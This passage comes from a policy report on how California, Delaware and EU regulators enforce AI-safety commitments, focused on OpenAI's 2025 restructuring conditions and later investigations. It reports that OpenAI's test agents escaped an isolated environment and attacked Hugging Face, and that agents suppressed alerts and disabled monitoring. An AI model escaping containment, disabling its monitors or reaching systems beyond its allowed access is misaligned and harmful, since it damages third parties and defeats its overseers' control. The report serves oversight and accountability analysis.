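The MOU has no end date and terminates only if both sides consent in writing (paragraph 27). Unless ordinary contract law excuses it, OpenAI therefore can't get out of the MOU by persuading a judge that circumstances have changed, as a company under a consent decree can. But a future attorney general could release OpenAI without a judge's approval, a public comment period or a stated reason, whereas the FTC had to publish its reasons when it cancelled Rytr's order.

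### Delaware's statement

Delaware's conditions are nearly the same as California's. Not For Private Gain (2026) compared California's MOU with Delaware's statement clause by clause and found counterparts in Delaware's statement for 19 of California's commitments. The differences mostly concern California itself. Only the MOU covers the location of the headquarters and the assets the nonprofit holds for Californians.

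The duplication is useful because each state has its own version of the terms. If a future California attorney general released OpenAI from the MOU, Delaware's conditions would remain.

California has a signed contract that names a court, but Delaware's conditions are in a declaration by its attorney general, so Jennings would probably rely more on her existing powers over charities. Those powers are strong, since Delaware law governs the duties of both boards. After the deal, she told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom", a warning the coalition quoted.

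### Three layers of force

OpenAI's safety commitments have legal force in three different ways. Some appear in more than one layer.

| Layer | Main safety terms | Who can enforce it | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the state | All of the commitments | The attorney general | The attorney general and the nonprofit together |
| The PBC's charter | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the Foundation appoints them | The Foundation and other shareholders | The PBC, with the Foundation's approval for key terms while it holds Class N shares |
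| Contract between the PBC and the Foundation | The SSC's approval right; free staff and technology for the Foundation | The Foundation | The PBC and the Foundation |

The SSC's approval right is the Foundation's most direct power over safety, but the contract that creates it has the weakest outside enforcement of any part of the arrangement. The Foundation and the PBC, the two parties to the contract, have nearly the same directors. If the PBC ignored the committee, the Foundation's directors would have to act against a company that most of them also direct.

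The MOU partly makes up for this by requiring the contract to exist. If OpenAI cancelled the contract, the state could sue for breach of paragraph 9. But the MOU's only parties are the attorney general and the nonprofit. A lawyer from OpenAI's operating company signed it, but only on the nonprofit's behalf. California's most direct contract claim would therefore be that the nonprofit had failed to make the PBC comply. That claim is reasonable, since the nonprofit can replace the PBC's directors, but it adds a step that the state could have avoided by making the PBC sign too.

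Paragraph 8 has a similar problem. OpenAI promised to put the mission-only rule in the PBC's charter, and it did so when it filed the charter. If directors later weighed profits in a safety decision, they would violate the charter, but OpenAI could argue that it had not breached the MOU. The state would probably answer that a promise to adopt a rule implies a promise to follow it. Shareholders could sue over the charter directly, but those other than the Foundation have little reason to complain that directors cared too much about profit.

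### Gaps in the wording

The MOU does not define "safety and security". Under paragraph 8, the term covers anything the SSC decides in its official role, so the committee can bring a subject within the mission-only rule by taking it up. It is unclear what else counts, though a military contract or a decision to cut the staff who test models might. The coalition regretted that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying, where OpenAI's profits may conflict with its mission. By September 2026 OpenAI had not publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security".

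The SSC's powers are also hard to determine. Paragraph 9 quotes one line from a document that the nonprofit's board approved on September 15, 2024, but OpenAI had not published the rest by September 2026. The approval right must be "consistent with current practice" as it stood before the restructuring, which outsiders cannot check either. If the committee rarely blocked anything in 2025, OpenAI could claim that a weak approval right satisfies the clause.

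OpenAI must give California "advance notice" of material changes to the committee's authority, but paragraph 11 doesn't specify how many days. Such changes are not on the list of matters requiring 21 days' notice, so the state cannot charge the nonprofit for expert advice on them. OpenAI does not need the state's consent. It could not abolish the power to halt releases without breaching the MOU, but it might narrow the committee's role less obviously, for example by giving the committee less time to review each model.

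The Foundation's control of the PBC could also end, because paragraph 2 lets the nonprofit's board decide whether to give up the Class N shares. Giving them up would probably count as a "change of control" and require 21 days' notice, but the MOU does not define the term. The board would still need a good reason under charity law, since the shares are among the nonprofit's most valuable assets.

Bonta said protecting children was his "top priority" (Claims Journal, 2026). But paragraph 12 only requires OpenAI to "continue to undertake measures" to reduce risks to teenagers and others, a requirement that almost any measure would satisfy.

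The other weak promise concerns the OpenAI Charter, a statement of principles that commits OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. Paragraph 4 requires the PBC to publish the Charter, which "describes the principles the PBC will use". A lawyer in Jennings's office called this a key concession, but the coalition pointed out that the commitment is not in the PBC's certificate of incorporation, where it would bind the company. The MOU also identifies the Charter by its web address instead of attaching a copy, so OpenAI might claim it can edit the page.

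### How critics and defenders read the deal

The coalition that had asked the states to block the first plan published a comparison of the old and new structures in November 2025. The coalition judged the final deal a "substantial improvement" on the December 2024 plan but still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

| Safeguard | Structure from 2019 to 2025 | December 2024 plan | October 2025 deal |
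|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only for safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit control | Over management | None | Over safety and security, and the choice of PBC directors |
| Attorney-general oversight | Yes | No | Over the nonprofit's remaining powers and the new conditions |
| Commitment to a majority-independent board | Yes | None | Yes |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
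| Promise to stop competing and assist | Yes | Not by default | Yes, as part of the published OpenAI Charter |
| Nonprofit's financial share | About 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Roughly 9–19% | 26%, plus a right to more shares if the PBC's value rises at least tenfold |

People who follow OpenAI closely disagree about the deal because they compare it with different baselines. Nearly every term in the table is an improvement on the December 2024 plan, but the nonprofit lost powers it held under OpenAI's previous structure, including general control of the business, the right to govern AGI and a claim to profits above the caps.

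Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's remaining control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it fired Altman, but it reinstated him after almost all of OpenAI's employees supported him. That episode supports Weissman's doubts more than it refutes them, because the board had far broader legal powers then and still could not make its decision last.

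Fortune (2026) reported that Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies nonprofits, thought the changes showed that OpenAI was putting profits ahead of its products' safety. Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025) reported that Musk's lawyer dismissed the agreements as a "hastily arranged deal". That description is hard to accept, since Jennings's review had lasted more than a year.

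A stronger legal criticism is that the states applied the wrong test. The legal experts Obsolete consulted thought OpenAI should have had to prove that the restructuring would advance its mission. In the MOU, Bonta relies on OpenAI's assurance that the deal is "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the nonprofit. The MOU contains no finding that the deal makes humanity better off. The attorneys general may have believed that it did, or doubted they could win a trial, but the MOU doesn't explain their reasoning.

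The financial terms could also affect safety. The Foundation receives extra shares if the PBC's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the coalition feared that this would bias the SSC towards speed. Paragraph 8 partly addresses this concern. Because the Foundation is a shareholder, the committee may not consider the value of the Foundation's stake when deciding whether to release a model. A committee member could still reason that a richer Foundation would do more good, and so again use the mission to justify considering a financial interest.

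Defenders of the restructuring emphasise that OpenAI needed far more money than a charity could raise. Senator Chris Coons praised the deal for keeping a nonprofit in control while giving the company "the flexibility it needs to compete" (*Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). Lawrence Cunningham, who runs a corporate governance centre at the University of Delaware, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he liked the use of a public benefit corporation (PBC), which he called a "clear and durable vehicle" for goals beyond profit. That description fits OpenAI's PBC better than most others, because an ordinary PBC would have let directors weigh profit even in decisions about safety.

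Todor Markov, a former OpenAI employee, thought the outcome was better than he had expected. He told Obsolete that the overlap between the boards mattered less because the nonprofit's directors still owed a duty to the mission, which the attorneys general could enforce. They had that power before the deal, but now they also have written terms, regular meetings and a right to see the SSC's contract. If they use these narrower powers, they may protect the public better than they did with the broad power, which they had largely left unused.

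The coalition doubted that part-time directors could oversee a company with thousands of employees, and wanted the SSC to have full-time staff and outside experts. The nonprofit can already get much of this help under paragraph 13, which requires the PBC to provide the staff, technology and other support the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is needed, the nonprofit's board decides, so the directors have the power to fix a staff shortage on the committee.

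## The first year of OpenAI's conditions

When California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced OpenAI's concessions in October 2025, he assured the public that "safety will be prioritized" (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan*, 2025). Less than thirteen months later, he sued OpenAI, alleging that it put growth and rapid development ahead of safety.

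The lawsuit followed an incident in July 2026. AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

Most public reviews of OpenAI's compliance have come from critics. Not For Private Gain (2026), the coalition that opposed the first restructuring plan, reviewed the conditions in early September. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website, graded the company around the deal's first anniversary. Both groups want tougher oversight. They rely largely on public material, so a condition may look neglected only because OpenAI has said nothing about it.

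### Compliance by clause

| Condition in the MOU | Latest public evidence | Apparent status |
|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission on safety (paragraph 8) | The rule is in the PBC's charter, but OpenAI had not explained how it reads "safety and security" (September 2026) | Adopted; effect unknown |
| The SSC has an approval right (paragraph 9) | OpenAI had not published the contract that creates the right (September 2026) | Unclear |
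| The SSC's chair stays off the PBC's board (paragraph 10) | Zico Kolter sat only on the nonprofit's board (October 2026) | Met |
| The SSC can halt a release (paragraph 11) | Kolter testified to two formal requests for delay (2026 trial) | Committee has sought delays |
| OpenAI continues measures to protect teenagers and others (paragraph 12) | OpenAI says it has built protections and will keep improving ChatGPT; at least eight states are suing (November 2026) | Probably met, because the duty is so weak |
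| The PBC gives the nonprofit the staff it needs (paragraph 13) | No public sign of staff dedicated to oversight (September 2026) | Unclear |
| A second director serves only the nonprofit (paragraph 14) | Paul Christiano joined the board (September 9, 2026) | Met |
| Most PBC directors are independent (paragraph 15) | Critics were still asking which directors OpenAI counts (September 2026) | Unclear |
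| The PBC reports publicly every year (paragraph 17) | The first report was due around late October 2026 | Unclear |
| Senior staff meet the attorney general's office (paragraph 18) | OpenAI says it has "engaged" with the office (November 2026) | Unclear |
| The nonprofit gives notice of major changes (paragraph 19) | OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner (September 2026) | No known breach |

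OpenAI has most clearly complied with the conditions on board membership, which outsiders can check against a list of directors. Compliance with the conditions that matter most for safety depends on contracts, meetings and decisions that OpenAI has kept private.

Some of the criticism concerns things the MOU does not require. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reported that OpenAI removed the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured, and *OpenAI Report Card* counted this against the company. But the mission the states agreed to protect does not contain that word. Its absence is still a loss, because a director who wants to release a risky model can more easily claim to serve a mission that does not mention safety.

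*OpenAI Report Card* also objected that OpenAI had dissolved four safety teams over about two years, including its Preparedness team shortly before the Hugging Face incident. The MOU sets no minimum for the PBC's own safety staff. The SSC could perhaps demand one as a "mitigation measure", but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it tried.

### Kolter's testimony

The best evidence that the committee has used its powers is its chair Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the passage that Not For Private Gain quoted, he recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review. He reported no pushback when the committee used its authority.

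A court heard this evidence, which makes it more reliable than a company announcement. Kolter had some interest in presenting his committee as effective, but a false account would have been risky because OpenAI's records could contradict it. The passage leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long and why.

It also omits the dates of the delays. The committee is older than the MOU, so one or both delays may have come before the states' conditions. Earlier delays would still help the states, because paragraph 9 ties the committee's approval right to its practice before the restructuring. OpenAI could hardly claim that this right was nominal if the committee had already used it to hold back models.

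Kolter said the committee had "requested" delays, whereas paragraph 11 lets it require them. The difference has not mattered yet because nobody resisted. The committee can hold up a release without a formal order by not finishing its review until it sees better test results, and this seems, from Kolter's account, to have been its usual method. But the method works only when managers want approval to release something.

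In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The nonprofit had hired people for grants and general operations but had not appointed a chief executive.

Paragraph 13 of the MOU makes the PBC responsible for the committee's staffing and leaves the nonprofit's board to decide what it needs, although *OpenAI Report Card* treats staffing as the Foundation's duty. If the committee has no staff of its own, its members may never have asked for any. In that case the PBC would not have broken paragraph 13, though a state could question whether the nonprofit's directors had taken enough care.

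The committee may instead rely on the PBC's safety employees. They know the models best, but their own work is part of what the committee has to check.

### The nonprofit's board

When Not For Private Gain published its review, OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director that paragraph 14 requires. OpenAI appointed Christiano, an AI safety researcher, on September 9, seven weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face incident and about seven weeks before the deadline.

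OpenAI could have satisfied paragraph 14 with a banker or a university president, but it chose someone able to question technical evidence. Kolter is also no longer the only director who can consider the nonprofit's interests without owing duties to the PBC. *OpenAI Report Card* called the appointment a last-minute step and suggested a public-relations motive, but seven weeks is not really the last minute, and the motive matters less than the choice.

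Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on the PBC's board as well. In July 2026 OpenAI had added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards, so that year the Foundation gained two directors who sit on both boards and one who does not. Not For Private Gain noted that Vélez and Vince run companies that are significant enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. To remove a PBC director for ignoring the committee, Kolter and Christiano would need at least four votes from colleagues who serve with that director on the PBC's board.

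In May 2026 a coalition called EyesOnOpenAI asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, according to Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*. *OpenAI Report Card* put the contract at $20 billion, dated it to about two months after the MOU, and reported that chief executive Sam Altman, president Greg Brockman and director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras.

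The conditions require policies on conflicts of interest but do not ban outside investments, so a personal stake does not by itself breach them. The states would need to know who approved the contract, whether anyone with a stake took part, and whether the terms were fair. The coalition also asked Bonta to evaluate OpenAI's "adherence to its commitments in the MOU", according to the Economic Security Project, which published the request. Teri Olle, who directs the group's California arm, urged him to "revisit his agreement" before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The lawsuit Bonta filed six months later was about unsafe testing instead.

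### The first annual report

The PBC's first public report on its progress toward the mission was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring. It is unclear whether OpenAI had published it by early December. OpenAI would have little to gain from arguing that "annual" gives it until the end of the year, because two of the officials who negotiated the deadline are investigating it.

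Not For Private Gain proposed eight subjects for the report. Among other things, it wanted OpenAI to disclose:

- when the SSC had required safeguards or delayed a model, and what staff and funding it had
- how the committee had learned of safety incidents
- whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon
- whether the nonprofit's control would survive a public share offering
- what OpenAI had done to prepare for its promise to stop competing with a safer project close to building AGI

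These are sensible questions, but paragraph 17 does not require OpenAI to answer them. California can seek the same information privately before its meetings with OpenAI's staff, and private answers would probably be more useful to an enforcement office.

### What the committee knew about the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI had warnings before its models attacked Hugging Face. According to Not For Private Gain, staff linked suspicious activity to a test on June 27 but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On July 4 agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI made a repair and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. It realised that its own models were responsible for the attack only after Hugging Face had raised the alarm.

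The public does not know whether anyone told the SSC about the earlier problems. Not For Private Gain asked whether the decisions broke the mission-only rule. A violation would be hard to prove, because paragraph 8 governs the PBC's directors, and the June and July decisions may never have reached them. An engineer who resumed a test to meet a deadline would not have broken the rule.

The MOU also does not ensure that such news reaches the committee. Kolter receives the safety information that the PBC's directors receive, but if managers do not tell the directors about an escaped agent, the MOU does not separately require them to tell Kolter. A duty to report serious incidents to the committee within a few days would have closed this gap.

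If the committee had known, it could probably have intervened through its oversight of development. But paragraph 11 mentions only halting a "release", and the incident shows why that is a problem. OpenAI's most serious known failure of the year happened before release and before the committee's usual review had begun.

After the incident, OpenAI announced that the SSC would oversee its investigation. This is an appropriate job for the committee unless the investigation must also cover whether the committee missed warnings. OpenAI says it has since published independent reports on the incident, which may help, but an outside reviewer who answered to the states would be better placed to judge the committee.

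The incident also exposed weaknesses in the Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets the risk thresholds mentioned in paragraph 11. OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. Not For Private Gain pointed out that by September 2026 the published version was 17 months old and did not mention the committee's power to stop a model. The framework had also left the safeguards for "critical" capabilities to a future update, and OpenAI had not yet written them when it decided that Astra, an unreleased model, had critical capabilities in cybersecurity.

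On August 18 OpenAI announced new safeguards, an update to the framework and steps to slow its training in the meantime. Ten days later it restarted its largest training run. The MOU does not require OpenAI to keep the framework up to date, so the delay in updating it did not by itself breach the MOU.

In May 2026, OpenAI also published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 (California's law on advanced AI) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI can be penalized under SB 53 for breaking this policy, but the policy omits several promises in the Preparedness Framework, including the one to stop further development of a model that reaches critical capabilities. It also applies mainly to models used outside the company, while the Preparedness Framework covers internal use too. The safety promises more relevant to July 2026 were therefore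 in the Preparedness Framework, which had no statutory penalty of its own.

### The investigations

Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face incident in September 2026 and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On November 2, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware's justice department had also served a subpoena.

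Officials without a special agreement with OpenAI made similar demands. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office reported in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* that fifteen states had asked the company for an explanation. *OpenAI Report Card* noted that the FTC served civil investigative demands on OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic on October 14. The FTC's demands covered safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and could be the first step towards a consent order like those Facebook and Twitter signed.

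In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) described this as an accusation of stonewalling. OpenAI replied that it had engaged "constructively" with Bonta's office and would continue to.

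The two accounts are hard to reconcile without seeing the correspondence, but OpenAI did tell Bonta's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. In the introduction to its complaint, the state does not specify whether OpenAI disclosed this in response to a subpoena, at a meeting under the MOU or voluntarily. It also does not give the severity of each incident, and some may have been trivial.

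California could also have used the MOU. If Bonta's office had asked for a list of incidents before a quarterly meeting and OpenAI had refused, the state would have had a straightforward claim for breach of paragraph 18. But a subpoena can require particular documents, and a court can enforce it without interpreting that paragraph's phrase "timely information".

### The lawsuit

California Attorney General Bonta filed *People v. OpenAI* in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and up to 100 unidentified defendants. Its caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance statute.

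The unfair-competition claim rests heavily on OpenAI's own statements. California alleges that the company assured the public that its experimental tests were strictly controlled and constantly overseen. The state claims that OpenAI instead deliberately removed safeguards from models during testing, missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped, and failed to follow its internal policies. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports a further allegation about events after July: in October, OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

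This part of the case uses the same basic argument as the FTC's complaint against Facebook, that a company misled people about the protection it gave them. OpenAI has already supplied some evidence by acknowledging that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident", as Not For Private Gain recounted. The state has a strong claim if it can point to a specific promise to monitor all such tests. If OpenAI only described its general approach, it can argue that the approach's failure doesn't make the description false.

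The nuisance claim does not depend on a broken promise. A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with a community's health, safety or use of property. California argues that OpenAI's tests endanger anyone who relies on computers connected to the internet. The state's examples are power grids, hospital systems and financial institutions, according to Barmann (2026) in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*. Bonta compared AI models to cars and toys, which companies may not build or test without safeguards if the products can hurt people. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), which announced the suit, the California Attorney General's Office objected to making the public pay to protect itself from OpenAI's "unsafe experiments".

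Nobody has yet reported an attack by OpenAI's agents on a power grid or hospital, so a court may hesitate to treat the danger of one as an existing nuisance. But California also alleges that agents have already attacked databases of widely used code, public information websites and foreign government databases containing health information. This gives it better evidence of harm than the FTC had against Rytr, when the agency could not identify any published fake review.

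California wants the court to order changes in OpenAI's practices, impose civil penalties and make the company give up profits from the conduct. "Abatement" in the complaint's title means ending the nuisance. Barmann reported that the state was also seeking monetary damages, but the caption lists penalties and equitable relief. The size of any penalty could depend on whether the court counts incidents, misleading statements or the people who saw them, much as in the Reader's Digest case.

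An injunction would be harder to write than a penalty. An order to test models "safely" would be about as vague as the one the Eleventh Circuit rejected in LabMD. A judge could more easily enforce an order to monitor every test of a specified kind, end a test when an agent leaves its environment, and report each escape to the state by a fixed deadline.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge" that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new system for identifying when agents act against the company's instructions. His complaint has some merit, since models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. Not For Private Gain acknowledged this but considered OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious. Common industry practice might help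 OpenAI defend its testing as reasonable, but any false statement about that testing would still be false.

After the incident, OpenAI also wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, to propose shutdown controls and independent audits under SB 53, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The MOU contains neither. If OpenAI now thinks the law should require independent audits of every leading developer, it would struggle to argue that a court-ordered audit would be unreasonable.

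### Whether the case relies on the MOU

The caption of the complaint does not cite the MOU, and the introduction does not accuse OpenAI of breaking it. California's case therefore appears to rest on general law, although the state's lawyers could still use the MOU as evidence of what OpenAI had promised. The MOU sends disputes to San Francisco Superior Court, but the choice of court doesn't show whether the case rests on the MOU, because the state could sue a San Francisco company there anyway.

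Bonta had good reasons to prefer general law even if he believed OpenAI had broken the MOU. Under general law he could seek penalties and sue the PBC directly, which the MOU does not allow. The conduct he alleges, poorly contained tests and misleading statements about them, also does not clearly violate any one paragraph of the MOU. To prove a breach of paragraph 9 or 11, he might have had to show that OpenAI kept the SSC from using its powers, and he may not know what the committee was told.

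### What the conditions added

Supporters can argue that the conditions gave the states information and the standing to act, but the case that they improved the states' information is weak so far. There is no public sign that OpenAI's regular meetings with California alerted the state to the problems of May and June. Bonta opened his formal investigation about six weeks after OpenAI had announced the incident publicly, and he then had to use subpoenas. The best evidence that the conditions did inform the states is the figure of more than 80 incidents, and it would count for much more if OpenAI had disclosed it under the MOU before July.

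The argument about legal standing is weaker. Bonta could have sued under both laws even if he had never signed an agreement with OpenAI. Florida had no such agreement, but in June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident, it sued over ChatGPT's alleged harms under its own laws on unfair practices and public nuisance. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable, while California has not named him as a defendant. Boone reported that at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT by November. The MOU gave California an additional right to sue for breach of contract, but the state does not appear to have used it.

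So the lawsuit fits the view that the conditions added little. The evidence from inside OpenAI is more favourable to the conditions. Kolter's committee had delayed models, and Christiano's appointment met a requirement that OpenAI might otherwise have ignored. Without the states' pressure, OpenAI might also have gone ahead with its December 2024 plan to end the nonprofit's control. But not all of the committee's work can be credited to the MOU, because the committee had its role before the deal. Neither the committee nor the second director prevented the July attack.

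The conditions may become more useful if OpenAI sells shares to the public. The Foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion by September 2026, and investors will want to know whether the Foundation will keep control and whether the committee's contract will continue. OpenAI would then have a commercial reason to settle its disputes with the states, much as it did when funding depended on the restructuring. California could use a settlement of *People v. OpenAI* to add terms the MOU lacks, such as a deadline for reporting escaped agents and an outside reviewer with access to the tests. If a judge entered those terms as an order, the state could seek contempt sanctions if OpenAI broke them.

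## European commitments made binding: TikTok Lite and the AI Act

The European Commission, the European Union's executive, can make commitments offered by a company under investigation legally binding without going to court. It does this by issuing a commitment decision, which also closes the case and is the nearest European counterpart to an FTC consent order. The company does not have to admit a violation, and the Commission gives up the chance to establish one.

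The Commission first accepted commitments under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, in a 2024 case about TikTok. The AI Act gives it a similar power over the developers of the most advanced AI models.

### Paying people to use TikTok

In April 2024 TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain, with a program that rewarded people for using it. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2024), the Polish version of its official summary of the case, lists five tasks that earned points: watching videos, liking them, following creators, inviting friends and logging in every day. Users could exchange points for gift cards from companies such as Amazon and PayPal, or for virtual coins to give to creators.

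The DSA requires the largest platforms to assess the serious risks their services create for society (Article 34) and to reduce them (Article 35). A platform must do a new assessment before launching a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. TikTok had decided after a preliminary analysis that the rewards program would have no such effect, so it skipped the full assessment. The Commission suspected that rewarding people for continuing to watch could encourage addictive use, and that TikTok's safeguards were inadequate. The European Audiovisual Observatory noted particular concern about children, because TikTok seemed to lack effective age checks.

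TikTok failed to comply with a request from the Commission, which opened formal proceedings on April 22 and warned that it might suspend the program. TikTok suspended the program itself two days later. On July 22 the company offered two commitments without admitting a violation, and on August 5 the Commission made them binding indefinitely.

TikTok committed to withdraw the program from the EU and not to launch any program whose aim or effect is to get around the withdrawal, directly or indirectly. The second commitment addresses the problem in Armour, where the U.S. Supreme Court would not extend a decree beyond its words. TikTok could not avoid the commitment by renaming the points or changing the five tasks, because it covers a new program's effect as well as its aim.

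According to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024), any breach of the commitments would immediately count as a breach of the DSA. The Commission would not have to prove that the rewards were addictive or that TikTok should have assessed them. Swipe Insight's *TikTok Ends TikTok Lite Rewards Program in Europe After EU Commission Investigation* (2024) put the maximum fine at 6% of global revenue. Unlike the US government, the Commission can impose the fine without going to court.

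Fortune (2024) called the outcome the first major victory under the DSA. TikTok gave up fairly little, since the program was less than four months old, had reached only two EU countries and was already suspended. The Commission could also check compliance easily, because TikTok must send it a risk assessment before launching any similar reward and a public rewards program would be hard to hide. An AI developer's promise to keep its test environments sealed would be much harder to check from outside.

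The Commission has since accepted more complicated commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* reported deadlines of two to twelve months, depending on the commitment.

### How Article 93 works

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks, and places extra duties on providers of models that pose a "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control over an AI among such risks.

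*Article 93* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider take steps to comply with the Act, or reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission can also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before any such request, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider.

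A provider can offer commitments during this dialogue if its model poses a systemic risk and the commitments would reduce such a risk at EU level. The Commission may then make them binding and declare "no further grounds for action", or it may refuse them. A provider whose only failing was a missing copyright policy could not use this route, because writing one would not reduce a systemic risk.

Suppose the AI Office is worried about agents escaping from tests. The developer might offer to monitor every cybersecurity test, cut off any agent that reaches the internet, and report the incident to the AI Office within three days. If the Commission accepted the offer, the developer would have legal duties that are not in California's agreement with OpenAI, and the Commission would close the matter without a fine.

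It is less clear what would happen if the developer then broke a binding commitment. The DSA expressly allows fines for this. Article 101 of the AI Act allows fines for infringing the Act, ignoring an information request, blocking an evaluation, or failing to comply with a measure "requested" under Article 93, but it does not separately list commitments that the developer volunteered. The Commission could argue that a binding commitment is equivalent to a requested measure, but it would be safer to reopen the case and prove an underlying infringement, which the FTC does not have to do when it enforces a consent order. The Commission could reduce the problem by stating in its decision how each commitment carries out a specific duty under the Act.

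### The powers that began in August 2026

The duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. The €15 million maximum applies only to companies with turnover below €500 million. PPC Land, writing about a draft of the procedure rules, reported that full enforcement begins in August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025.

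These ceilings depend on the size of the company, so the Commission avoids the American argument over how to count violations. But as a share of annual revenue, the AI Act's limit is about a third of what Facebook agreed to pay in 2019.

The European Commission's inspection powers are stronger than any in the FTC's orders. Its procedural rules, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), let it request access to a model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and the computers that run it, up to the level of access the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would show what the Commission's evaluators did, which should make it harder to prepare a model for the test.

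The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the evaluation. It must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with any AI provider, or have had a contract with one in at least the previous twelve months. The developer can object to an expert but does not choose one. This arrangement is clearly more independent than Facebook's, in which the company selected and paid PwC. However, the Commission decides whether to evaluate a model at all, while an FTC assessor has to return every two years.

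The Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. There must be an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. A threat of suspension worked quickly on TikTok, and a similar threat might work on a developer about to release a model.

The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, Pisonero Hernández reported that 40 of the Office's 140 employees worked on AI safety. The Office can also get advice from a panel of 60 independent experts, and it has opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers. The channel could matter more than staff size, since often only employees can see problems inside a developer's test environment.

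### Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission does not appear to have used its power under the AI Act to make commitments binding. No such decision was public by early December 2026, four months after enforcement began. The Commission's known actions against developers have been requests for information.

Commission officials were already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' hacking incidents two days before its new powers took effect, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. In September, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported use of the powers, information requests to developers the Commission did not name. Technology commissioner Henna Virkkunen later said the first requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people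 use models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot escape, according to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Its requests to the companies concerned OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face and an Anthropic model's unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying the Euronews report, added that the companies had volunteered documents but the AI Office had found them insufficient. According to the European Commission, its expert panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

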